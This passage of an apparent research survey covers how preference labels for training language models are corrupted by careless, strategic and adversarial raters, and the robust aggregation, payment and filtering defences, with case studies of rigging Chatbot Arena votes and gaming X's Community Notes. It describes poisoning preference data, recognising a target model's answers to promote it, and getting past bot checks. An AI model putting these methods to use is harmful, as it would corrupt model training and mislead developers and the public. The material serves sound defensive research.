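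Having many raters makes the extreme cases unlikely. If the other raters' reports come independently from one smooth distribution over at least five features, the gain from lying very probably stays below a limit that depends on how much the result's resistance to being moved varies with direction. Let Λ be the strongest resistance in any direction divided by the weakest. The limit is between (1 + Λ) / (2√Λ) and Λ. With equal resistance in all directions, Λ is 1 and a rater gains nothing by lying. With Λ = 4, the limit is at least 1.25, and with Λ = 100, it is at least 5.05. More raters do not reduce these limits, because the polarisation remains. But a rater gains a lot only if their target is in a very particular place, so El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect strong incentives to lie to be rare in practice.

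One proposed fix is the skewed geometric median, which weakens the pulls on polarised features. With the right rescaling, a rater in a large crowd gains nothing by lying. But that rescaling depends on which features the rater cares about, and nobody has proved that a suitable one always exists or shown how to compute it.

The alternative is to take a separate median for each feature, which is strategyproof if the features can vary independently. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite a 1984 result by Kim and Roush that, with two features, every strategyproof rule that treats raters equally and responds smoothly to their reports is a generalised version of separate medians. Separate medians can produce results that make no sense. If three raters each want to spend a whole budget on a different project, the median for every project is zero, whereas the geometric median gives each project a third. Strategyproof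 rules for language models also achieve at most 1/k of the best welfare in the worst case.

### The price of preparing for the worst attacker

Research on image classification provides a clear measurement of what is lost by assuming the worst about an opponent. In adversarial training, a model learns from images that an opponent has altered slightly to cause mistakes. *Adversaries with Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) describes this opponent as an extreme kind of strategic opponent, one who gains from every error. Most real opponents would gain from only some errors. An online seller, for example, wants a product to look more expensive, not cheaper. The opponents in this research alter images but not labels, so the results apply to preference learning only by analogy.

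Ehrenberg and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos of animals and vehicles in ten classes. A model classified 93.1% of untouched photos correctly after ordinary training and 79.8% after adversarial training, a drop of 13.3 points. Under a full attack, the ordinary model got every photo wrong, while the adversarially trained one classified 45.5% correctly. If all errors matter equally, adversarial training is the better choice once an attacker controls more than about 23% of the photos.

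Other opponents did less damage. The researchers tested the adversarially trained model against opponents with a single target per class, such as one who wants dogs mistaken for cats and gains nothing from any other mistake about dogs. Accuracy averaged 69.9%, ranging from 59.8% to 77.3% depending on the targets. Training the model against the opponent's actual targets instead raised accuracy by at least 6 points on average, even for the hardest targets. Ordinary adversarial training had also trained the model to resist errors that the opponent did not want.

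Even rough knowledge of the opponent's aims helped the developer. The table shows the results when the developer knew only that the opponent wanted animals mistaken for vehicles or vehicles mistaken for animals.

| Training | Untouched photos | Worst opponent of this type | Full attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 79.8% | 67.4% | 45.5% |
| Against this type of opponent | 85.1% | 73.4% | 33.4% |

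The last column shows the risk of guessing the motive wrongly. Training against a single set of targets was riskier still. If the real opponent had different targets, the model did worse in the worst case than after adversarial training, even when the researchers hedged by training evenly against all one-target opponents.

Robust training on preference data can have the same drawback. WDPO and KLDPO moved away from the clean model even when no labels were flipped. A developer who suspects, for example, that a company wants its products praised could apply stricter safeguards to comparisons that mention products than to the rest. The image results suggest that this would preserve more of the honest data but leave the other comparisons easier for an attacker with a different aim to corrupt.

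### What careless raters lose

If raters make only careless errors, and those errors are normally distributed, the mean is more accurate than the median. In large samples, the median is about 64% (2/π) as efficient, so the median of 100 scores is about as accurate as the mean of 64. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the mean of 100 scores typically misses by 0.20 points and the median by 0.25. The developer would need about 157 raters to reduce the median's error to 0.20.

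The median is less accurate than the mean when scores are normally distributed and all raters are honest, but this disadvantage is modest if attackers are present. Suppose honest scores centre on 5 and every attacker reports 10. With three attackers among 100 raters, the mean is still slightly more accurate overall, but with four, the median is. As the number of raters grows, a smaller share of attackers is enough to make the median better, because random errors shrink and the attackers' bias does not. With 10,000 raters, that share is about 0.35%. The comparison also depends on the normal distribution. If careless raters often give extreme scores, the median can be more accurate than the mean even without attackers.

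Taking the median loses more information when the labels are pairwise. Each label is one of two values, so the median is the majority's choice, whether the split is 51–49 or 95–5. The Bradley–Terry model estimates the reward gap from the size of the majority, so the median alone is not enough to estimate it.

A developer who treats careless labels as corrupted also loses much of the benefit of collecting more data. Random flips average out as labels accumulate, but a robust method's error bound includes a term in ε that does not shrink with more labels.

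Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, looked for a middle ground. They call it "over-pessimistic" to assume that ordinary people give fully adversarial feedback, and they cite behavioural research in which people's errors shrink as they get used to a system. In their model, a system shows a person two options in each round and learns from the choice. In round t, the probability of choosing A is

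σ(u(A) − u(B) + c), where |c| ≤ C × t^(ρ − 1)

Here u is the person's true utility, σ is a rising function such as the one in the Bradley–Terry model, and c is the error. The error can point in any direction and depend on everything that has happened so far. Its maximum size starts at C and shrinks over time, more slowly for larger values of ρ, which lies between 0 and 1. By round 10,000, the maximum has fallen to a hundredth of C if ρ is 0.5 and to a tenth of C if ρ is 0.75, but it stays at C if ρ is 1.

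Cheng and colleagues then put a lower limit on the loss that any learning method incurs over T rounds by showing options other than the best one. In the worst case, this loss grows at least in proportion to the number of features times the larger of √T and T^ρ. Over 10,000 rounds, √T is 100 and T^ρ with ρ = 0.75 is 1,000, so the fading errors can cause ten times as much loss as chance alone. Earlier research had found lower bounds of the same order for arbitrary corruption with the same total size. The milder assumption therefore doesn't seem to make learning easier, but Cheng and colleagues call this only a hint because the earlier bounds concern different sets of options and different utilities.

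Careless raters need not be as harmful as attackers, because random errors mostly cancel, whereas the model limits the size of errors but lets them point in the most damaging direction. The assumption that errors fade may also suit the users of a recommendation system better than paid raters, who can get more careless as they tire.

### When honest dissent looks like corruption

Many robust methods identify bad labels by how poorly they fit the rest, but an honest minority's labels also fit poorly. Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer concise answers and 30 prefer detailed ones. A method that drops the worst-fitting 30% of labels will remove the minority's labels, leaving unanimous support for concise answers. A method with negative trust weights can count the minority's 30 labels as 30 more votes for concise answers.

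TriTrust-PBRL learns such weights together with the rewards, which lets it correct reversed answers but can also lead it to reverse the labels of a sincere minority. Hosseini and colleagues tested it on every mixture of ten simulated raters. When reliable raters outnumbered those who reversed their answers, it found the right rewards about 99% of the time. They describe this as "a majority rule rather than a correctness guarantee". Four raters with sincerely opposite tastes could produce the same labels as four who reverse the truth, and the method would treat both groups the same way. A minority that disagrees only sometimes would probably fare better. Simulated raters who reversed their answers at random a quarter or half of the time ended up with weights near zero or slightly positive, so their labels had less influence but were not reversed.

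Tests with real people confirm that filters remove dissenters. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) searched 22 datasets and found only two that still included responses from known spammers, meaning raters who had failed quality checks. In one, 123 people, 19 of them spammers, had rated the safety of 350 conversations. The other was a survey of 207 crowd workers, 40 of them spammers, about their experiences. The researchers ranked the raters with three common methods, two that estimate each rater's quality and one that measures agreement with other raters, and removed the lowest scorers.

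Removing a rater improves the classification only if that rater is a spammer, so a filter beats doing nothing only if more than half of the raters it removes are spammers. In the survey of crowd workers, no method achieved this at any setting. In the safety data, two of the three did, but only when they removed fewer than 10% of the raters. Removing more than about 5% generally moved the average labels further from those of the genuine raters, even though 15% to 19% of the raters were spammers.

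Fleisig and colleagues traced the failure to the methods' wrong assumption that spammers answer at random. Most of the real spammers had labelling patterns like everyone else's, and the few who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly. Someone who always gives the most common answer agrees with the crowd more often than a thoughtful rater with unusual opinions. The quality checks may have misclassified some people, since honest raters also fail attention tests. Still, the results fit the earlier finding by Jagabathula and colleagues that removing a handful of suspicious workers helps, and they suggest removing no more than that.

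### How much disagreement is error

Deleting dissenting raters would do little harm if nearly all disagreement came from rater error. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two preference datasets in which several people judged each pair of chatbot answers. Raters preferred different answers in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair. Raters' preferences about length played a part in 38% of cases in the first dataset and 44% in the second. Mistakes in the answers, which raters may have missed or weighed differently, played a part in 14% and 24%.

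Matters of taste or unclear prompts influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, a 2025 position paper, attributes the remainder, less than a quarter, to pure annotation error. The paper separates errors, which are made for invalid reasons and which better instructions can reduce, from human label variation, which developers should keep.

The 75% figure is rough because it comes from the researchers' own reading of a few hundred examples, and they agreed only moderately when they labelled the same examples independently. Taste and carelessness can also affect the same label. Ghafouri and colleagues found that people often contradict their own earlier ratings, so some apparent differences of taste may instead be inconsistency in one person's ratings over time.

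Reward models tend not to reflect these disagreements. Zhang and colleagues found that standard models predicted about as strong a preference where raters were split as where they agreed. This held even when the models were trained on every rater's label, not just the majority's choice. Filtering out dissenters before training would make such a split impossible to recover.

Some methods try to remove careless labels but keep the minority's. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) adapts Dawid and Skene's approach so that each group of raters can have its own correct answer. A rater who disagrees with the crowd still counts as reliable if they agree with their own group, but loses influence if they disagree with both.

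They tested NUTMEG on 150 simulated raters, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority group. As the groups disagreed about more items, majority voting and the older statistical models got steadily worse at recovering the minority's answers, while NUTMEG still recovered most of them. Its estimates of how careful each rater was correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, one of the filters that Fleisig and colleagues tested. MACE can therefore lead a developer to mistake good raters for careless ones.

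NUTMEG did less well for the minority than for the majority, mainly because it had fewer labels from the minority. Each item had five labels in total, so about a third of the items would have had none from the minority. NUTMEG also requires knowing which group each rater belongs to, and it still treats raters who disagree with their own group as mistaken.

Before choosing a method, a developer can check whether it is reasonable to assume that each item has one correct answer. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) divides the variation in labels into parts due to the item, the rater, and the relationship between the two. The assumption is defensible if most of the variation comes from the items and ambiguity consistently predicts the errors. In the paper's case study, much of the remaining variation came from the raters and their relationships to particular items, which is evidence against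 the assumption.

### Whether a dissenting label is an error at all

Statistics can show that a disagreement is systematic, but whether it is an error depends on what the developer wants the labels for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the developer's own judgement to cases the developer has no time to consider. They can give evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, so that their choices bind the developer because of whom they represent, whether or not they are right. The table applies these roles to Coyne's examples.

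| Question for the rater | Role of the label | Is a dissenting label an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Extends the developer's judgement | Yes, if the developer would have chosen differently |
| Is this medication dose correct? | Evidence about a fact | Yes, if it gets the dose wrong |
| Is it offensive to repeat these song lyrics? | Evidence about a community's views | No, the share of people who dissent is part of the answer |
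| Should the chatbot take a position on a political controversy? | Authority to decide | No, it is a vote that may lose |

Removing outliers makes sense in the first row. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model based on human feedback, it said it was aligning the model to its researchers' preferences, and it tended to reject applicants who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. Coyne finds the filter mostly consistent with that aim. The same filter would be counterproductive if the developer wanted to learn what the public finds offensive. Coyne argues that such mismatches between filter and aim contribute to "majoritarian collapse", in which a system ignores minority preferences that it should take into account.

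The case for filtering out minority labels on factual questions depends on the raters being equally well informed. If they are, a label that differs from the majority's about a dose is more likely to be wrong, but a lone pharmacist may be right when everyone else is guessing. Coyne therefore recommends selecting raters for their expertise on such questions.

Because one dataset usually mixes these kinds of questions, Coyne suggests splitting the work into separate processes, each with its own raters, instructions and way of combining labels. A developer could then use strict outlier removal for medical facts without applying it to judgements of offensiveness. This would cost more, and someone would still have to decide how much each process counts in the final model.

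According to Coyne, raters have authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer has agreed to let them decide. A crowd that signed up through an online marketplace usually meets neither condition, so the argument from authority usually does not protect its dissenters. The developer does not have to respect their labels as votes, but their dissent is not evidence of carelessness or attack either.

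### The case for guarding the minority's channel

Defenders of robust methods can reply that any protection for unusual labels also protects attackers who imitate them. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem in distributed training. When honest computers hold different data, the server can hardly tell an attacker from an honest outlier. Bolatov and colleagues' method left an error floor that rose with honest disagreement, and no other method can avoid such a floor. The floor on squared error grows at least in proportion to the attackers' share times the variance among honest participants.

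Allouah and colleagues propose a remedy that shows how the two aims conflict. Before combining the submissions, it replaces each one with the average of its nearest neighbours, leaving out as many of the most distant submissions as there may be attackers. This makes honest submissions more alike, so the next step is less likely to discard them. Applied to the seven raters' scores of 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 9, with one possible attacker, it turns the honest 9 into 5.5. It also leaves the 9 out of the averages for everyone who wants 5 or less. The reason to use the method is that it would treat an attacker's 9 in the same way.

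Rules that give extra weight to neglected participants are especially vulnerable to attack. Some distributed training methods give this weight to computers whose data the shared model fits badly. *FUSE* (2026) points out that the extra weight makes these computers' updates unusually large, so a common defence that filters out large updates suppresses the participants the rule should protect. Without the filter, an attacker can pose as a neglected participant and get the same extra weight. MaxMin-RLHF has a similar weakness, since a single rater could change its result by pretending to be worse off.

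The aims do not always conflict. An and Du suggest modelling raters' different preferences explicitly, partly as a defence, because an attacker can then no longer steer one average that stands for everyone. But a separate group is easier to outnumber than the whole crowd. Suppose a developer trains a separate reward model for a group with 50 honest members in a crowd of 1,000 honest raters. An attacker would need 51 accounts claiming to belong to the group to outnumber its members, compared with 1,001 to outnumber the whole crowd.

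The harm those 51 false accounts can do depends on what the group's reward model controls. If it shapes only the answers that the group's own members see, the attack harms only those 50 people. If the group can block answers for all users, the false accounts can also block answers for all users.

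## Telling the kinds of rater apart and designing for a mixture

A developer who knew each rater's motive could match the defence to the rater, but labels alone do not reveal the motive, however many the developer collects. In the model of Kleine Buening and colleagues, a strategic rater's labels follow the Bradley–Terry model under a false reward function. An honest rater who actually has that reward function would produce labels with the same distribution.

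In the example with detail and warmth, one rater cared only about detail but pretended to dislike warmth. That rater's labels match those of a person who likes detail and really does dislike warmth. Suppose the developer initially thinks a rater who labels this way is nine times as likely to be sincere as strategic. Both explanations give any set of labels the same probability, so the odds are still nine to one after a million labels. An attacker who labels consistently from a false reward function is just as hard to identify.

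A rater who lies on only a few comparisons is easier to catch, because there may be no single reward function that fits all their labels. Degan and Merlo (2008) studied the same problem with voters in *Do Voters Vote Ideologically?*, which asked whether data could refute the idea that people always vote for the candidate closest to their own position. Data on the same people's votes in several elections can sometimes refute it, but data from a single election never can. Suppose positions run from 0 to 10. Someone who votes for a candidate at 7 over one at 3 must be above 5. If the same person votes for a candidate at 1 over one at 5 in another election, they must be below 3, so no single position explains both votes.

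When Degan and Merlo applied their test to postwar US national elections, sincere voting could explain nearly all the individual votes. This does not prove that the voters were sincere, and a rater who sticks to one false reward function would pass the same kind of test.

### Evidence beyond the labels

The table shows how each kind of rater would respond to five further sources of evidence. The measured entries come from real people, the simulated entry comes from artificial accounts, and the inferred entries follow from the report's definition of each kind of rater.

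| Evidence | Noisy rater | Strategic rater | Attacker | Sincere dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated items | Contradicts earlier answers (measured) | Repeats the false answer (inferred) | Repeats the false answer (inferred) | Repeats the honest answer (inferred) |
| Gold questions | May pass but be inconsistent elsewhere (measured) | Passes unless a wrong answer helps their cause (inferred) | Passes to build a good record (inferred) | Passes on facts, may fail on taste (inferred) |
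| Small trusted sample | Differs from it on scattered items (inferred) | Differs where a lie helps (inferred) | Differs on the target (inferred) | Differs on matters of taste (measured) |
| New rule or stakes | Labels as before (inferred) | Changes the lie or stops lying (inferred) | Switches to whatever now does most damage (inferred) | Labels as before (inferred) |
| Links between accounts | Errs independently of others (inferred) | May match allies (inferred) | Uses many accounts on one target, with faked differences in viewpoint (simulated) | Matches people with similar views (inferred) |

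The measured entries are for ordinary raters whose motives nobody had established beforehand. A rater motivated by payment can look careless or careful depending on the pay, so changing the pay is the most direct way to identify one.

Repeated items work best when one answer is clearly better. If a rater's picks follow the Bradley–Terry model and the reward gap is 1, even an attentive rater who sees the pair twice will give different answers 39% of the time. A rater who also flips 20% of labels by mistake will give different answers 46% of the time, which is hard to tell from 39%. With a gap of 3, the figures are 9% and 35%, and twenty repeated pairs would usually be enough to separate the two raters. The developer has to space the repeats out so that raters don't remember their first answer.

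Gold questions miss some of this inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues found that people who passed attention checks and answered unambiguous items consistently still contradicted themselves on other items.

A small trusted sample can show which group of raters agrees with the developer, but on matters of taste even careful people disagree. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) recruited four committed computer science students to judge answers to open-ended questions. The students had unlimited time and judged criteria such as reasoning and writing style separately. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement, their agreement never exceeded 28 and was below 12 in 17 of 20 cases.

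A developer can clearly separate a strategic rater from a sincere dissenter only by changing the rule or the stakes. For example, the developer could announce that one batch of labels will train the model and another will not. A strategic rater has no reason to lie in the unused batch, so a consistent difference between the batches would be suspicious. But a rater who expects the developer to compare the batches has a reason to tell the same lie in both. Honest raters may also take less care over labels that nobody will use.

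### Labels with no preference behind them

These tests assume that raters have preferences to report, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many labels do not express a stable preference. They draw on survey research going back to Converse (1964), who found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave what looked like random answers. They sort labels into four types and recommend a different response to each:

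- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view but has to choose something. The developer should exclude it or give it less weight.
- A constructed preference is a view that the rater forms on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind. It carries some information, but a different wording might have produced a different answer.
- A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the task, such as confusing instructions. The developer should fix the task or screen the raters.
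- A genuine preference is reasonably stable, and the developer can train on it.

To tell these cases apart, a developer can show a rater the same item at different times, reword it, change the order of the outputs, or compare the rater's answers to different items that involve the same value. Contradictions over time suggest a non-attitude, while contradictions between wordings suggest a constructed preference. A rater who consistently reads "helpful" as "informative" when the developer meant "supportive" will pass all these checks, and detecting the misreading takes interviews or a statistical comparison between groups of raters.

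In the PRISM dataset, some people rated an identical exchange more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the two scores differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. These proportions cover only contradictory labels, so they don't show how many labels overall fail to reflect a preference. The classification also depended partly on whether the content gave people anything to have a view about.

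PluriHarms compared 281 pairs of harm ratings, each pair given by one person to two wordings of the same request. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other in about 71% of pairs and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person rated a request about disabling a reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

Correcting for a flip rate does not help when raters have no real preference, because their labels have no correct version to recover. Suppose 40 of 100 raters have a real preference, and 30 of them prefer A. The other 60 have no view and tend to pick the longer answer, which is B, so 40 of them choose it. The developer sees a 50–50 split, and the correction leaves it at 50–50 whatever flip rate the developer assumes.

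Removing inconsistent raters could help, but it would keep strategic raters and attackers who report consistently, and their labels would pass as genuine preferences. If 5 of 100 raters are strategic and the filter removes 40 honest ones, the strategic share rises from 5% to 8.3%. Filtering can also skew the result. In PluriHarms, the more consistent raters judged content to be more harmful, so keeping only them would probably produce a stricter model. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves the trained reward model.

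### Paying a crowd that includes attackers

Some mechanisms work for a mixed crowd without identifying which kind each rater is. In *Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds*, Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang (2021) designed payments for a crowd of payment-seeking raters and attackers, and believe they were the first to handle both together. They call the payment-seeking raters "strategic", but these raters don't care about the result. The attackers ignore the money, share what they know with one another and can submit anything.

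Like Kong and Schoenebeck's, the scheme pays raters for the information their reports share with other people's. For two raters whose labels are x and y, the payment is

½ × the sum over all x and y of |P(x, y) − P(x)P(y)|

where P(x, y) is how often the two labels occur together and P(x)P(y) is how often they would if they were unrelated. Suppose the items are balanced and both raters are right 80% of the time. Each of the two ways of agreeing then occurs 34% of the time and each way of disagreeing 16%, compared with 25% for unrelated labels. The payment is ½ × 4 × 0.09 = 0.18 points, the same as under the Dasgupta and Ghosh scheme.

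The simplest version compares each rater with another chosen at random, who may be an attacker. A payment-seeking rater might then gain by adapting to the attackers. In a large crowd, this gain is provably at most about 4ε, where ε is the share of attackers. With 5% attackers, the limit is 0.2, which is more than the entire payment for honest work. Collecting more labels does not lower this limit.

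The better version uses robust statistics to calculate the payment:

1. Pair the rater with every colleague, using different items for each. This gives one batch of paired labels per colleague.
2. Estimate how often each pair of labels occurs together, using a robust algorithm by Qiao and Valiant. An attacker can corrupt only their own batch, and the algorithm's error shrinks as the batches grow.
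3. Calculate the rater's payment from this estimate.

Another version uses the robust estimate for the output as well as the payments. It assumes Dawid and Skene's model, in which each item has a correct answer. The robust algorithm estimates raters' error rates from one group's labels, and the developer uses those rates to infer the correct answers from a second group's labels. The inferred answers are the output and also determine a third group's pay. The groups take turns in these roles, so no rater's labels affect the answers that determine their own pay.

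With enough raters and items, whatever the attackers do, honest reporting is an equilibrium up to a small error, and no other equilibrium pays noticeably more. Answering without looking always pays less. For the version with paired batches, the proof covers only equilibria in which all the payment-seeking raters behave alike, so Schoenebeck and colleagues cannot rule out one in which they behave differently and some earn more than they would by being honest.

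Only a very small share of raters can be attackers. Qiao and Valiant's theorem allows at most 1/900 of the batches to be corrupt, or one attacker in a crowd of 900. The version based on Dawid and Skene's model allows at most a third of that share, or one rater in 2,700, and less if good and bad answers tend to receive similar labels. These limits come partly from the learning algorithm, so a better algorithm could raise them. The paired version also requires each rater to label at least as many items as there are other raters, unless the developer pays only a random subset of the crowd.

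Raters who care about the trained model are outside the payment-seeking group, so they have to count towards the 1/900. The payment formula does little to discourage them because, as in Kong and Schoenebeck's scheme, a rater who reverses every label earns as much as an honest one.

A developer who has a few trusted raters does not need to assume that the others want money. *Elicitation and Aggregation of Crowd Information* (Radanovic, 2016) studies crowds that report on something that changes over time, such as air pollution, when the developer knows that a few particular participants are honest. A reputation system then limits how much misreporting can harm the combined estimate, whatever the strategy or motive. For preference data, the trusted raters would also need tastes that represent those of the users.

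### Older models of mixed participants

Economists and computer scientists studied similar mixtures before anyone applied them to rating. In *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, Eliaz (2002) considers a group of n participants, up to k of whom are "faulty", without anyone knowing which. The faulty participants may be mistaken, malicious or a minority with unknown preferences. In equilibrium, the other participants must have no reason to change what they do, whoever the faulty ones are and however they behave. If k is zero, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. If k is n − 1, each participant's choice must be best whatever everyone else does, as under a strategyproof rule.

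Eliaz also requires the result to stay acceptable when the faulty participants misbehave, which good incentives do not guarantee. Under the median, each of the seven raters does best by reporting their honest score for the chatbot's caution. But if the raters who want 6 and 9 turn faulty and report 0, the median falls from 5 to 4.

Eliaz proved that a suitable mechanism exists for goals that meet two technical conditions, if there are at least three participants and k is less than n/2 − 1. This allows two faulty participants out of seven, or 48 out of 100, which is a far larger share than one in 900. The proof assumes that participants know each other's preferences, but raters usually don't.

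In *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005) distinguish three kinds of participant. Byzantine participants may do anything, altruistic ones follow the rules even against their own interest, and rational ones break the rules if they gain by it. Aiyer and colleagues object to treating every rule-breaker as an attacker, because everyone may benefit from selfishness, and then no realistic limit on the number of attackers would hold. They built a service in which people store backups of each other's files, and it tolerates up to (n − 2)/3 Byzantine participants even if all the others are selfish.

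They also separate two goals a developer could adopt. A system can make following the rules the best choice for selfish participants, or it can keep working even when they exploit the rules. The second goal is weaker, but it may be enough for a developer who cares about the final model and not about whether each label is honest.

The backup service has two advantages that a rating project may lack. A trusted authority admits the members and gives each one identity, so nobody can open extra accounts. The computers also sign their messages, so if one promises to store a file and later returns the wrong data, the two messages prove the misconduct, whereas a false preference leaves no such proof.

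Aiyer and colleagues count selfish participants who collude as Byzantine. *Distributed computing meets game theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) instead looks for equilibria in which no member of a group of up to k participants can gain, even if the whole group deviates together. It also extends the results to allow up to t participants with unexpected goals. These results are for secret sharing and joint computation, and assume that participants want to learn the correct answer. Strategic raters want to change the answer, so the results do not carry over directly.

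### Public chatbot leaderboards

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. It had collected just over 2 million votes by October 2024. The site ranks the models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. Researchers also use its data to train reward models, so bad votes can affect training as well as the ranking.

Zhao and colleagues describe three sources of unreliable votes. Apathetic visitors vote at random, and adversarial ones promote a particular model. Arbitrary votes come from visitors who do their best on a question with no clear winner. They took 55,000 votes from the site, treated them as correct, and recalculated the ranking after changing some. When 10% of the votes were random, Mistral-7B fell from 36th place to 41st and Llama-2-13B rose from 39th to 34th. When 10% of the votes came from attackers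 promoting Mistral-7B, it rose from 36th to 29th.

Because the site hides the models' names until after the vote, an attacker has to recognise the target model's answers. A company that wants to promote its own model can check how probable each word of an answer is under that model. For the three models tested, this method recognised 91% to 100% of the target's answers and rejected 87% to 90% of the others. In October 2024, Zhao and colleagues sent 100 automated prompts to the live site and got past its bot checks. They voted for a tie each time to avoid distorting the ranking.

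The three kinds of vote are hard to separate afterwards. A random vote on an open-ended question looks like an honest one, and attackers can hide by asking open-ended questions. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing how each visitor ranks the models overall, since people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which models are better. This works only for visitors who vote often. Zhao and colleagues would keep the arbitrary votes, because a near tie between two models is useful information.

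Far fewer votes can change the top of a leaderboard. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) shows that removing 0.003% of the votes can change the leading positions. The paper also describes an experiment in which a few hundred false votes among 1.7 million significantly changed the top rankings. These tests target the most influential votes, so the same number of careless votes would usually change the rankings much less.

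*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes an attack on Chatbot Arena, whose team learned of it from the researchers in August 2024 and worked with them on defences. Proposed defences for such sites include requiring visitors to log in, limiting how often they vote and looking for malicious voting patterns. Logins and vote limits make false votes harder to cast, whatever the voter's motive.

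### X's Community Notes

Community Notes is the crowdsourced fact-checking system of the social network X. Contributors write notes on misleading posts and rate each other's notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). By January 2025 they had submitted 127 million ratings on 1.85 million notes, and 7.9% of the notes had helpful status. These figures come from *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Stanford and X.

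The system's central algorithm looks for notes that people with different views both find helpful. It predicts each rating as

overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

and fits all these numbers to the ratings. A note needs a helpfulness score above about 0.40 to appear publicly. The fitting procedure penalises large helpfulness scores more than large viewpoint scores, so it attributes one-sided support mainly to viewpoint.

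Suppose a note has an average number of ratings, all of them 1, the overall average rating is 0.17, and the raters are neither lenient nor harsh. If half the raters have a viewpoint of −0.5 and half have 0.5, the note's helpfulness score is about 0.72. If all of them have a viewpoint of 0.5, the score is about 0.35 and the note stays hidden. A large group therefore can't publish a note just by supporting its own side, and the algorithm doesn't have to treat sincere disagreement as error.

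The rule still makes many mistakes when all the raters are honest. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated datasets of about 1.84 million ratings each. The rule failed to publish 30% to 40% of the helpful notes in the most favourable conditions, and more than 80% when raters varied widely in leniency.

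When about 12% of raters were attackers who gave low ratings to every note they found helpful, the system published no truly helpful notes, even though the attackers did not coordinate. When about 20% were attackers who targeted only helpful notes with one viewpoint, they suppressed all of those notes and left the others unaffected. Honest raters' biases made targeted suppression easier. Between 5% and 19% of raters could suppress nine tenths of the targeted notes, depending on how polarised the honest raters were and which notes they chose to rate.

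The system removes raters as unreliable if their ratings match the final decisions less than two thirds of the time. In the simulations, this filter caught most of the attackers when there were few of them. Once attackers made up about 12% of the crowd, they changed the final decisions, so their ratings matched and the filter kept them. Checking raters against a trusted sample from outside the crowd would not have this weakness.

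Selvam and colleagues studied attackers who want to get a bad note published. They first rate older notes the way people with chosen viewpoints would, so that the algorithm places their accounts on different sides. Then all the accounts rate the target note, usually as helpful. In a simulation, 100 accounts rated 100 notes each, and the algorithm assigned them viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4. The algorithm cannot distinguish such an account from a sincere person with the same rating history.

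Up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores could then have passed the threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings. The estimated cost was $30.50 per note, with $30 for ten phone-verified accounts and 50 cents for the time spent rating. This estimate covers only the central algorithm, not X's other safeguards.

A rating of "not helpful" can raise a note's score. With the raters' viewpoints fixed, the algorithm in effect fits a line to the ratings and uses the line's value at viewpoint zero as the score. If the existing raters are all near −0.5 and give high ratings, a low rating from someone at −1 makes the line steeper and raises its value at zero. Someone who wants the note published may therefore have a reason to rate it "not helpful".

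X uses several safeguards against this kind of attack. It looks for accounts with suspiciously similar rating patterns, which are easier to detect if attackers reuse the same accounts on many notes. It also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. Finally, it requires helpful ratings from both sides, but the attackers' accounts already meet that condition.

Contributors can rate any note they like, but X also asks some of them to rate particular notes. As part of the study, X added a check that recalculates a note's score from these requested ratings alone and blocks the note if the result differs too much from the original score. Attackers cannot count on X asking their accounts to rate a note. If X asked 1% of contributors about each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, which would raise the estimated cost to about $3,000.

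This check works without identifying anyone's motive and does not remove people with unusual views. Developers who assign comparisons to paid raters at random already have much of the same protection. They lose it if they let raters write their own prompts, as Chatbot Arena does, because an attacker can then choose what to vote on.
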